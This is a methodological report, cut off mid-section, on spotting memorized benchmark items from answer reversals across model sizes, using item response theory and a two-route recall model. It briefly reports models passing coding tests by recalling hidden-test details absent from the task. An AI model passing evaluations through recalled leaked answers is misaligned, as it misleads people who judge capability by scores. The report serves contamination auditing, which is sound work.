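# Detecting memorized benchmark questions from right and wrong answers across model sizes

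## Benchmarks, model families and the expected order of answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models include a correct answer to every question, so a program can grade thousands of responses without a human reader. People treat the score, usually the percentage of correct answers, as a measure of some ability such as mathematical reasoning or medical knowledge. The score is not a valid measure of that ability if a model memorized the answers because its training data included the questions.

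One way to look for memorized benchmark questions uses only which questions each model gets right or wrong. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and the larger versions usually do better. If a small version correctly answers a question that larger versions get wrong, it may have memorized the answer. This method is inferred from test theory, benchmark auditing and memorization research, and no known study has validated it for detecting leaked questions.

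In this report, an item is a benchmark question and its scoring rule. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, which may be wrong. A response matrix is a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per model and one column per item. An ordered family is a set of related models ranked from weakest to strongest.

The matrix below shows invented results for six models on five items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model size is counted in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The sizes are those of the six Qwen3 models from Alibaba that *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used as its main test family.

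| Model size | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Item E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 billion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 32 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Item D breaks the pattern because the 1.7-billion model answers it correctly and the 4-billion and 8-billion models do not. A reversal is a case in which a weaker model is more likely than a stronger one to answer an item correctly. A single right answer may be luck, so researchers who want to estimate the probability give the same item to the same model many times. Hu and colleagues collected 20 responses for each pair of model and item, so each cell of their matrix holds a success rate between 0 and 1.

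### Contamination, memorization and exploitation

Contamination here means the presence of a benchmark item, or a close variant of it, in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition in the field. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, distinguishes four routes by which a benchmark can reach a model: the item word for word, a paraphrase, the source document behind the item without its question-and-answer form, and a later discussion of the benchmark. These routes can affect a score differently, because training on the source document may teach a model the fact that a knowledge benchmark is meant to test, while training on the item with its key may teach it only which answer goes with that particular wording.

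The problem has grown with the training corpora, and test sets have leaked into base models (models not yet tuned for dialogue) as late as 2026. Developers mostly do not disclose what those corpora contain, as Braun points out, so outsiders cannot search them for the test questions. Anyone who chooses a model or tracks progress by benchmark scores therefore relies on an unknown mixture of ability and recall.

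A test item in the training data changes a model's score only if the model memorizes the item, so that it can recall the answer without working it out, and then uses the stored answer to respond. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, call the second step exploitation and measure it separately from memorization. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from classification tasks, including half of each test set. They then asked the model to fill in the label of each test item and measured memorization as the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen items. Finally, they trained the model on the task itself in the ordinary way and measured exploitation as the gap that remained in test performance.

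With 200 copies of the data in the training text, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. But in a run with 100 copies among 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia, the model showed 15 points of memorization and less than one point of exploitation. When the items came in the first third of training, exploitation rose as high as 17 points and exceeded the memorization measured by the fill-in test, which suggests that the test misses some of what a model has stored. BERT is tiny by present standards, so these figures will not carry over to current models, but the distinction between memorization and exploitation will. It limits everything that follows, because a response matrix records only whether each answer was right or wrong and so cannot reveal memorization without exploitation.

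### The expected staircase

The idea that right answers should fall into a regular order predates language models. In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman described a scale on which anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with five people and five arithmetic skills, ordered from easiest to hardest as counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The person who can divide has all five skills, and the person with a score of 2 can only count and add. On a perfect Guttman scale, the total score determines every answer. In a table with people in rows sorted by score and items in columns sorted by difficulty, the boundary between right answers (ones) and wrong answers (zeros) forms a staircase.

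Perfect staircases are rare in real data, so Guttman proposed a measure of how close a table comes to one. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of wrongly predicted answers divided by the number of all answers. Each test-taker's total score determines the predicted answers. By convention, a scale is acceptable at 0.90 or above. In the invented matrix, the 1.7-billion-parameter model has a score of 2, which predicts right answers on items A and B. It got A and D right instead, so two of the 30 answers are wrongly predicted, and the table passes with a coefficient of about 0.93 despite containing a clear reversal. A summary of the whole matrix is therefore the wrong measure for finding one odd item, and on a benchmark with a thousand items, a handful of reversals would barely change it.

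Guttman's rule is also too strict for models that answer with some randomness. The usual fix is to require only that the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises, an assumption called monotonicity. A 4-billion-parameter model may then miss an item on one attempt that a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family gets right, as long as the larger model gets the item right at least as often over many attempts.

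Departures from the expected order are common in benchmark data, and memorization is only one possible cause. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ranked models by their overall success on each of 25 benchmarks, then counted, for each item, the pairs of models in which the stronger one did worse. The share ranged from 4% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, to 26% on MedQA, a medical examination. These counts include differences that are pure noise. Each model attempted every AIME24 problem 32 times but every MedQA question only four times, and a weak model can guess on MedQA because it is multiple-choice, so the gap between the two figures probably overstates the real difference. The models also came from many developers. Sun and colleagues considered a benchmark's results orderly enough for their analysis if the share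 was below 30%, and all 25 benchmarks met that limit.

### The curve behind the staircase

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from a test-taker's ability and an item's properties. Its basic curve gives the probability P of a right answer:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The symbol θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker, here a language model, and b is the difficulty of the item on the same scale. The symbol a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the point where ability equals difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

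For an item with b = 1 and a = 1, a model with ability −1 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, a model with ability 1 has a 50% chance, and a model with ability 3 has an 88% chance. If a rises to 3, the same three models have chances of 0.25%, 50% and 99.75%. As a grows further, the curve approaches a vertical step, and Guttman's rule is the limiting case. If a = 0, the curve is flat and the item gives no information about ability. If a is negative, the curve falls, so weaker models are more likely to answer correctly than stronger ones.

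Analysts of language models use several versions of the item response model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates both a and b for every item of several safety benchmarks. Under that model, an item separates test-takers best when their ability is close to its difficulty, and the information it yields grows with the square of a. Sun and colleagues fix a at 1 for all items, so items differ only in difficulty. For multiple-choice tests, they add a guessing floor g, so that P = g + (1 − g)σ(θ − b). With four options and g = 0.25, the weakest model in the example has a 34% chance of answering correctly instead of 12%, so its success on the item is much less surprising.

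Sun and colleagues also tried letting the slope, a, vary from item to item. The simpler curve did better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of estimated quantities, and on the other four there were problems estimating the richer curve. For most of those benchmarks they had only 12 models, which is few for estimating a separate slope for each item. When a is fixed at a positive value, every fitted curve rises, so a reversal can appear only as a misfit between the curve and the data.

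### Monotone homogeneity

Language models' success rates need not follow an S-shaped curve. In 1971, Rob Mokken proposed the monotone homogeneity model, which drops the fixed shape and keeps three assumptions (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2021, *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*). All items measure one ability (unidimensionality). Once that ability is given, the answer to one item provides no further information about the answer to another (local independence). The chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. The curves may have any shape that meets the last condition, including plateaus and sudden jumps, and they may cross. The IRT curves above are special cases, as long as a is positive.

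Because curves may cross, one item can be harder than another for weak models and easier for strong ones. This cannot happen in a perfect Guttman scale, where the same pattern of answers orders both the models and the items. Mokken's stricter model requires items to keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, and Sijtsma and van der Ark report that whole sets of items rarely satisfy it. The search for memorized items does not need this consistent order, because it compares models within a column of the matrix and does not use the relative difficulty of items.

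Ability cannot be observed directly, so an analyst needs a proxy. Under monotone homogeneity, the number of right answers works because it ranks test-takers by ability, apart from random error. To check a particular item, analysts usually use the rest score, which is the number of right answers on all the other items. *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* warns that including the tested item in the score may confound the result. In the invented matrix, the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models both have a total score of 2, so neither counts as the stronger and the reversal between them on item D disappears. Without item D they score 1 and 2 respectively, so the reversal appears again.

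Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, group people by rest score and check whether the share of right answers ever drops from one group to a higher one. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* describes the standard software, which merges neighbouring groups that are too small to give stable proportions. A model family may have only six members, too few to form groups that could be merged, whereas 759 people answered the questionnaire that Sijtsma and van der Ark analyse. Sampling each model repeatedly makes its success rate more precise but adds no test-takers. Four of the questionnaire's 15 items show minor violations of monotonicity, even though it asks patients about difficulty in climbing stairs and so has no key that anyone could have memorized.

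Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, imagine a test with one mathematics item and one reading item. If the curves may rise and fall freely, a single scale can reproduce every combination of answers to the two items, but a position on that scale no longer means anything because it combines two abilities. They conclude that analysts should always impose monotonicity, even though curves without it often fit better. By the same reasoning, an auditor can read a falling curve as a sign that something besides the main ability is affecting the answers. The cause could be recall of a leaked answer or any second skill that the smaller model happens to have.

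### What an inference to memorization needs

The three assumptions of the measurement model are not enough to infer memorization from a reversal. Hu and colleagues looked for items that break the order and list item defects, model specialization and scoring artifacts as possible causes. They advise examining the items, responses and scoring decisions together. Memorization is the best explanation only if five conditions hold.

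- The order of the models is correct. If the supposedly weaker model is in fact the stronger one, its success needs no special explanation.
- One dominant ability governs the answers. This is hard to check with few models. When Sun and colleagues fitted versions with two or three abilities to their 15 smaller benchmarks, most of the fits failed to settle on stable values.
- The answer key is correct. Under a wrong key, a model that works out the true answer gets no point, and stronger models do that more often.
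- Prompting and scoring are comparable for all models. Hu and colleagues used one set of sampling settings throughout, while Sun and colleagues ran each model at the settings recommended for it. The form of the answer can matter as well: *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion and more, and its title ties such orderings to limits on length.
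- Exposure or recall differs between family members. The smaller model must have seen something that the larger ones did not, or must retrieve something that they fail to retrieve.

The condition on exposure can be hard to meet within one model family. Models of different sizes in a family typically share architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), pretraining pipeline and instruction tuning, as *CritICL* (2026) observes. This makes the comparison fair, since fewer things vary besides size, but it also makes it likely that a leaked item reached every model in the family. Exposure differs more among models from different developers, but so do their design and training, which makes the comparison less fair.

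### Ways to order a family

Parameter count is the simplest basis for ordering models by expected ability. Developers of open models publish it, and it is fixed before anyone looks at an answer, so leaked items can't influence it. It is a good guide to ability when the differences in size are large, but an unreliable one when they are small. Hu and colleagues found that on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 86.00% and Qwen3-8B 85.86%, while Qwen3-14B scored 88.12% and Qwen3-32B 88.10%. On 5,000 problems, the smaller model in the first pair leads by seven problems and in the second by one. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion model beat the 1.5-billion model by 25.22% to 24.55% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options, so both models are at the level of guessing and their scores can't be used to order them. Size is a much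 weaker guide between families. On PopQA, which asks short factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.34%, about ten points above the slightly larger GLM-4-9B.

For ordinary models, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count multiplied by the amount of training text. If every model in a family trained on the same amount of text, ranking them by compute or by parameter count gives the same order. The two orders can differ when a developer trains a small model for longer, and compute is then probably the better guide to ability. Compute doesn't account for data quality or for training on a stronger model's outputs, and many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate it.

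Ordering models by measured score comes closest to ordering them by ability on the task at hand, which is what monotonicity concerns. Both Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues order their models this way, separately for each benchmark, so Qwen3-8B ranks below Qwen3-4B on MATH and above it on GPQA. The method is circular because the same answers determine the order and are then used to find departures from it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their order test, which checks statistically whether an item's success rates are compatible with monotonicity, treats the estimated order as if it were known. Rest scores remove the influence of the item under test, but they don't help if much of the benchmark leaked. A small model that answers hundreds of items from memory rises in the ranking, possibly past larger models in its family, and its successes on the leaked items then look like those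 of a strong model.

Scores on a separate benchmark that is unlikely to have leaked would avoid this, if it measures the same ability. The order is reasonably safe when size, compute and the outside score all agree on it. A reversal between two neighbouring models is weak evidence of memorization when these measures rank the two differently, as they easily could for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics.

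## How memorization can create or hide a reversal

If a small model has memorized a leaked item and a larger model from the same family has not, the larger model may still do better on it by working out the answer. A reversal appears only when the small model's advantage in recall outweighs the larger model's advantage in ability. A mathematical model in which a right answer can come from either recall or ability describes this trade-off exactly.

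### The two-route model

We number the models in a family from weakest to strongest. On a given item, model i works out the answer by general ability with probability gᵢ and recalls the stored answer with probability mᵢ. Here g includes every success that does not come from recall, even lucky guesses, so it is not the guessing floor g in the IRT formula. Recall counts toward mᵢ only when the model uses the stored answer in its response, which Magar and Schwartz call exploitation.

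The model answers correctly if either route succeeds. If the routes are independent, both fail with probability (1 − mᵢ)(1 − gᵢ), so the chance of a right answer is

Pᵢ = 1 − (1 − mᵢ)(1 − gᵢ) = mᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)gᵢ

Success falls from model i to model i+1 when Pᵢ is greater than Pᵢ₊₁. Writing this in terms of failures gives the reversal condition:

(1 − mᵢ₊₁)(1 − gᵢ₊₁) > (1 − mᵢ)(1 − gᵢ)

The stronger model has at least as much ability, so 1 − gᵢ₊₁ is no larger than 1 − gᵢ. The condition can therefore hold only if mᵢ₊₁ is smaller than mᵢ, and the drop in recall must be large enough to outweigh the gain in ability. If the stronger model does not recall the item at all, the condition becomes

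mᵢ > (gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ)/(1 − gᵢ)

The right-hand side is the proportion by which the extra ability reduces the failure rate. If ability rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the weaker model needs a recall probability above 0.19 to outperform the stronger one.

Psychologists have also used the two-route formula for human memory. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes how Larry Jacoby modelled word recognition as coming from two independent processes, deliberate recollection (R) and an automatic sense of familiarity (F). The chance of recognition is then R + F − R×F. Jacoby saw that one success rate cannot determine two unknowns, and the same is true of a response matrix. A success rate of 0.84 fits a model with m = 0.8 and g = 0.2, but also one that has memorized nothing and has g = 0.84.

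### A leaked item with and without a reversal

The table applies the formula to six invented models. Their ability to solve the item rises steadily, and the only other difference between them is whether they recall the answer.

| Model | g | m if only model 3 recalls | P | m if recall rises with size | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
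| 3 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.975 |

If only model 3 recalls the answer, its success rate of 0.84 exceeds that of every larger model. Weaker recall would produce a smaller reversal. Model 3 beats model 4 when m is above 0.19, model 5 when m is above 0.44 and model 6 when m is above 0.69. At m = 0.3, it would beat model 4 but not models 5 or 6.

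If recall rises with size, success increases at every step and there is no reversal, although five of the six models have memorized the item to some degree. The item looks easier than it is, and an ordinary IRT curve still fits it closely. Suppose the abilities θ are such that the g column follows the basic curve with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. The success rates in the last column then lie within 1.5 percentage points of a curve with a = 1.6 and b = −1.25. An analyst who fits a and b to each item would see a somewhat easy item that separates strong models from weak ones unusually well.

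When exam questions leak, their discrimination tends to fall. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, simulated the theft of questions from a science test for medical school applicants. They assumed that 10% of 920 test-takers knew 11 of the 80 items in advance, and changed 90% of those test-takers' answers on the 11 items to correct. They picked low scorers somewhat more often because they expected weaker candidates to have more reason to cheat. The leaked items became easier and discriminated less. That motive has no counterpart in language models. If recall rises with ability, a leak can raise an item's discrimination, as it does in the table. A drop in discrimination is therefore a less reliable sign of leakage for models than for exam candidates.

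### Circumstances in which recall could fall with size

Larger models usually memorize more. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found this for passages inserted into training text, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that larger Llama models gained more from contaminated items on all but one benchmark. For memorization to cause a reversal on an item with a correct answer key, the item must be an exception to this trend.

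Larger models sometimes fail to recall text that smaller ones memorized, even when all sizes train on the same data. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) studied the Pythia family, whose models all saw the same text in the same order. Each model was given 32 tokens from a training passage, and the passage counted as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had, and 88.4% of those that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had. Some of the missing 4.4% and 11.6% are probably near misses, since one wrong token counts as a failure. Continuing a passage is also a different task from answering a benchmark question.

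#### Different data or numbers of repetitions

Researchers have found that exposure to test items differs between developers and between successive releases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, let them keep writing after their answer, and counted how many other test items they reproduced in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The same study tested two releases of Moonshot's Kimi model on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent benchmark. While working on nine of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. Neither comparison involves different sizes of one release, so the idea that a developer would expose a small model to an item more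 often than the larger models in the same release remains a hypothesis.

If that happened, the effect could easily be large enough. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted groups of benchmark questions into the training text different numbers of times. The smallest model scored 96.45% on questions it had seen 144 times. The largest scored 67.61% on questions it had seen four times and 52.06% on questions it had never seen. Every group had the same mix of seven benchmarks, so the figures indicate what would happen if a small model saw an item far more often than a large one.

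The four models in that experiment scored 96.45%, 95.50%, 96.05% and 95.40%, from smallest to largest, on the questions they had all seen 144 times. If g is each model's accuracy on unseen questions, the two-route formula gives a recall probability of about 0.94 for the smallest model and 0.90 for the largest. That small drop is enough to cancel a gain of almost ten points in ability, because when recall is close to 1, ability matters only for the few questions the model fails to recall. The difference of about one point between the smallest and largest models' scores may well be noise.

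#### Distillation and fine-tuning

Developers often produce their smaller models by distillation, which trains a small "student" to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.4-billion-parameter student with a model of the same size trained directly on the same million web passages. The directly trained model memorized 0.17% of the passages and the student 0.07%. The 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the directly trained small model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of these. Distillation thus reduces recall in the student. Because the student is usually the smaller model, this makes a reversal less likely. Distillation could produce a reversal if a developer distilled a larger member of the family and trained a smaller one directly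 on leaked text, but this is a hypothesis.

The same experiment includes another case of a larger model recalling less than a smaller one. The 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorized only about 80% of the passages that the directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model had. The comparison favours the small model because it made four passes over the data while the teacher made three, and because its total combines the passages it memorized in three separate training runs.

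Fine-tuning one member of a model family on test questions is a more direct way to raise its recall. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 54.42% to 57.10%. The uncontaminated 14-billion model of the same series scored 59.83%, so the order of the averages did not reverse, though the order on individual questions may have. An 8-billion model built on Llama gained more, rising from 48.38% to 60.14%, and narrowly overtook the 14-billion Qwen model. These were deliberate experiments, and there is no evidence here that a developer has contaminated only the small member of a released family.

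#### Later training and sampling

A model can forget a leaked item if it trains on enough clean text afterwards. Bordt and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter model had no remaining advantage on questions it had seen 144 times once it had trained further on about 100 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting, but a statistically significant effect remained for questions repeated 144 times. The paper suggests that this remaining effect may reflect differences between the groups of questions.

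Forgetting can cause a reversal only if the larger model forgets more than the smaller one, and the evidence that this happens is mixed. Bordt and colleagues contaminated partly trained versions of two OLMo models and found that the 7-billion-parameter model needed 5.9 times as many later training tokens as the 1-billion-parameter model to forget to the same degree. If both models train on the same amount of clean text after the leak, the smaller one forgets more and a reversal becomes less likely.

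Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, report the opposite relation with size. They trained small models on text that contained copies of the MATH test set, then repeated the training with more clean text. The extra text worsened predictions of the test solutions when the training text contained more than about 32 copies for 34-million-parameter models, but more than only about one copy for 93-million-parameter models. They increased the clean text in proportion to model size, which may explain part of the disagreement. Forgetting is documented, but the idea that the larger model in a released family forgets more is a hypothesis, and it depends on how much clean text each model was trained on after the leak.

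The stage of training at which the leak occurs also seems to matter. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training questions, and the models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set during pretraining became worse at predicting its solutions. Wang and colleagues introduced their contamination during fine-tuning, and neither four more rounds of fine-tuning on clean data nor later reinforcement learning (training by reward) on clean data removed it. After the reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 45.55%, compared with 40.53% for a clean model given the same training.

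Recall can also differ between models because an evaluator runs them with different settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores about twofold in models with little contamination and up to fortyfold in heavily contaminated ones. One unusual word can lead a model away from a long memorized solution. If an evaluator runs a small model at low temperature and a larger one at high temperature, recall could fall with size even though both models stored the item equally well. This effect on a model family is again a hypothesis.

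#### Explicit reasoning

Larger models may also recall less because they reason more. A model that writes out a solution step by step may reach an answer without using the one it memorized. The support for this hypothesis is only indirect. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) proposes that one direction in a model's internal activations controls the balance between reasoning and memorization. However, the paper defines memorization as reasoning that generalizes poorly to unfamiliar questions, which is broader than recall of a particular answer.

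Reasoning can also bring a memorized detail into the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software introduced it and concluded that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

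Even where reasoning does replace recall, a reversal occurs only if the larger model's reasoning is less reliable than the smaller model's recall. In the table, model 3 succeeds 84% of the time when it is the only model that recalls the answer. A larger model that relies entirely on reasoning would have to succeed less often than that for a reversal to occur, so displacement is most likely to cause reversals on items that are still hard for the larger model.

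### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is correct, a model gives the same answer whether it successfully recalls the key or solves the question. When the key is wrong, recalling it earns credit and a correct solution does not. Such items exist. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) changed 211 answers in a test of word meanings.

Leave aside, for the moment, mistakes that happen to match the wrong key. If the model follows its memory whenever the two routes conflict, its success rate is simply Pᵢ = mᵢ. If it follows its reasoning, the rate is

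Pᵢ = mᵢ(1 − gᵢ)

Suppose all six models in the table recall the wrong key with probability 0.5 and follow their reasoning when it disagrees. Their success rates are 0.475, 0.45, 0.40, 0.325, 0.225 and 0.125. Success falls with each increase in size even though recall is constant, so the rule that recall must drop applies only to correct keys. If recall instead rises with size as in the table, the rates are 0, 0.09, 0.24, 0.39, 0.36 and 0.225. A leak that caused no reversal under a correct key causes one here among the three largest models.

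A wrong answer key can produce the same downward pattern without any memorization. Suppose a question has four options, and a model picks the true answer with probability g and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three. Its chance of choosing the keyed option is then (1 − g)/3, which falls from 0.32 for the weakest model to 0.08 for the strongest. The curve's direction is therefore weak evidence about memorization, and its height is more informative. A success rate well above one third requires either recall or a shared error that leads models to the keyed option.

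Jacoby used a similar conflict to separate the two processes in human memory. He compared success rates when recollection and familiarity led to the same response and when they opposed each other, and used the difference to estimate the strength of recollection. For language models, subtracting m(1 − g) from m + (1 − m)g leaves g. Model 3 in the rising-recall case would score 0.44 under a correct key and 0.24 under a wrong one, and the difference of 0.20 is its ability. An auditor cannot observe both rates for the same leaked item. Groups of equally difficult items with correct and wrong keys might approximate this comparison, provided that the models recall both kinds equally well and follow their reasoning when it conflicts with memory.

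Faulty scoring of code has a related effect, because the tests may reject a correct program for lacking a detail that the task never stated. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. A model can rarely pass such tasks through ability alone, but it can pass by recalling the missing detail.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Memory researchers distinguish three possible relations between two routes: exclusivity, redundancy and independence (*A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*). In the two-route model, exclusivity means that recall and ability never succeed on the same attempt, so P = m + g. Redundancy means that the less reliable route succeeds only when the other does, so P is the larger of m and g. Under independence, P lies between these two values.

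The difference between these assumptions matters most when recall is weak. Suppose model 3 has m = 0.2 and g = 0.20, and model 4 has no recall and a success rate of 0.35. Model 3's success rate is 0.36 under independence and 0.40 under exclusivity, but only 0.20 under redundancy, where the reversal disappears. With m = 0.8, model 3 scores at least 0.80 under all three assumptions, so the reversal remains. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether the two processes use shared or separate mechanisms. Shared mechanisms would make recall and reasoning more likely to succeed and fail together.

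Exposure to a leaked item can also raise g. When Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, the models became more confident on similar questions they had not seen. Part of the improvement from such a leak comes from being better at that kind of question, but if g came from an uncontaminated model, the formula would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to recall.

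The formula also assumes that recall never turns a right answer into a wrong one. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately contaminated ten models with five benchmarks and measured how many of each model's correct answers stayed correct. It concluded that the models had memorized the questions and kept their general capabilities. However, a model that had memorized a different version of a question could still recall an answer that is wrong for the version it is given.

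The formula needs more caution when applied to averages over many items than to single items. The passages that Borkar and colleagues found easiest to memorize were also unusually predictable and compressible. If the same were true of benchmark questions, the ones models recall best might also be the ones they solve most easily. The average success rate would then be lower than the formula predicts from average recall and average ability. Jacoby's critics raised a related objection when they found correlations between the estimated strengths of recollection and familiarity. Jacoby and a colleague replied that averaging over items or people can create such correlations even if the two processes are independent on each trial. The recall probabilities of 0.94 and 0.90 derived above from Bordt and colleagues' results are averages over many questions, so they are only rough estimates.

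## Measuring reversals on a single item

The success rates in the two-route model are probabilities, which an auditor has to estimate from answers. Many published results contain only one answer per model and question, so the simplest measure of a reversal uses a single column of zeros and ones.

### Counting inverted pairs

An inverted pair is a pair of models in which the weaker one answered the item correctly and the stronger one did not. In the invented matrix, the results on item D are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 from the smallest model to the largest, so item D has two inverted pairs.

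If S of n models answer an item correctly, S(n − S) pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so this is the maximum number of inverted pairs. Dividing the number of inverted pairs by this maximum gives a measure that runs from 0, when no pair is inverted, to 1, when every model that succeeded is weaker than every model that failed. Item D has three right answers, three wrong answers and two inverted pairs, so its value is 2/9, or about 0.22. If all the models succeed or all fail, the maximum is zero and the item provides no information about order.

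Psychometricians have long used this calculation to find people with odd answer patterns. R Documentation's *Number of Guttman errors* describes software that counts the item pairs in which one test-taker missed the easier item and solved the harder one, then divides the count by the same maximum. For language models, the auditor instead takes one item and compares the models' answers to it.

With six models, this measure can hardly ever give strong evidence. Suppose that all six are equally likely to get an item right and that three of them do. The three right answers can be arranged among the models in 20 equally likely ways, and only one of these is a perfect reversal, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 1/20. The probability of a perfect reversal is 1/15 with two or four right answers and 1/6 with one or five. If success rises with ability, a perfect reversal is less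 likely, so 1/20 is the highest probability that monotonicity allows with three right answers. The two inverted pairs on item D are unremarkable, since 18 of the 20 arrangements have at least that many. More models would help, since a perfect reversal has a probability of only 1/252 with ten models and five right answers.

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted inverted pairs on 15 benchmarks. They used 11 models from four families and ordered each family by parameter count, which gave ten pairs per item. They scored each benchmark's quality as e^(−12r), where r is the share of inverted pairs. Their scores imply that about 12% of pairs were inverted on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and about 1% on ARC, a set of science questions.

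Qian and colleagues divide the number of inverted pairs by the number of all pairs, rather than by the most inversions possible given the number of right answers. An item that every model misses then counts as ten orderly pairs, so a benchmark can look orderly because it is too hard or too easy for the models. This may partly explain why only about 1.4% of pairs were inverted on AIME 2024, where the lowest-scoring model solved nothing.

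Their filtering results also show how common inverted pairs are on individual items. When they kept only items scoring above 0.40, 58% remained, and with a cutoff of 0.15, 84% remained. If they scored each item by the same formula from its ten pairs, 42% of the items had at least one inverted pair and 16% had at least two. Some of these inversions may be noise, but it is hard to tell how many because the paper describes its decoding as greedy (always choosing the likeliest next word) in one place and gives a temperature of 0.7 in another. Either way, one inverted pair is too common to single out an item.

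### Why one answer per model is not enough

Even strong memorization can be almost undetectable in a single run. In the two-route example where only model 3 recalls the leaked answer, the six success rates are 0.05, 0.10, 0.84, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The most likely result of one run is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, with probability about 0.19. This result has only one inverted pair, between models 3 and 4, out of a possible nine. If the three right answers were assigned to models at random, 19 of the 20 possible arrangements would have at least one inverted pair.

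A more striking run would also be inconclusive. If only model 3 answered correctly, three of the five possible pairs would be inverted, but a single right answer placed at random produces at least three inverted pairs half the time.

Repeated sampling solves part of this problem because it can distinguish a model that succeeds 17 times out of 20 from one that succeeded once by luck. Hu and colleagues built the order test in BSDProbe, a method released in September 2026, on this idea. BSDProbe also describes where each item's success rises along the model order, how abruptly it rises, and how well the answers support that rise, but only the order test matters here.

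### Fitting the best rising sequence

In the test, each model first answers the same item T times, with T = 20 in the main experiments. Hu and colleagues kept the prompt, sampling settings and scoring rules fixed and turned off the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models. A program extracts a final answer, such as an option letter, from each response and marks it right or wrong. If model i is right kᵢ times, its observed success rate is rᵢ = kᵢ/T.

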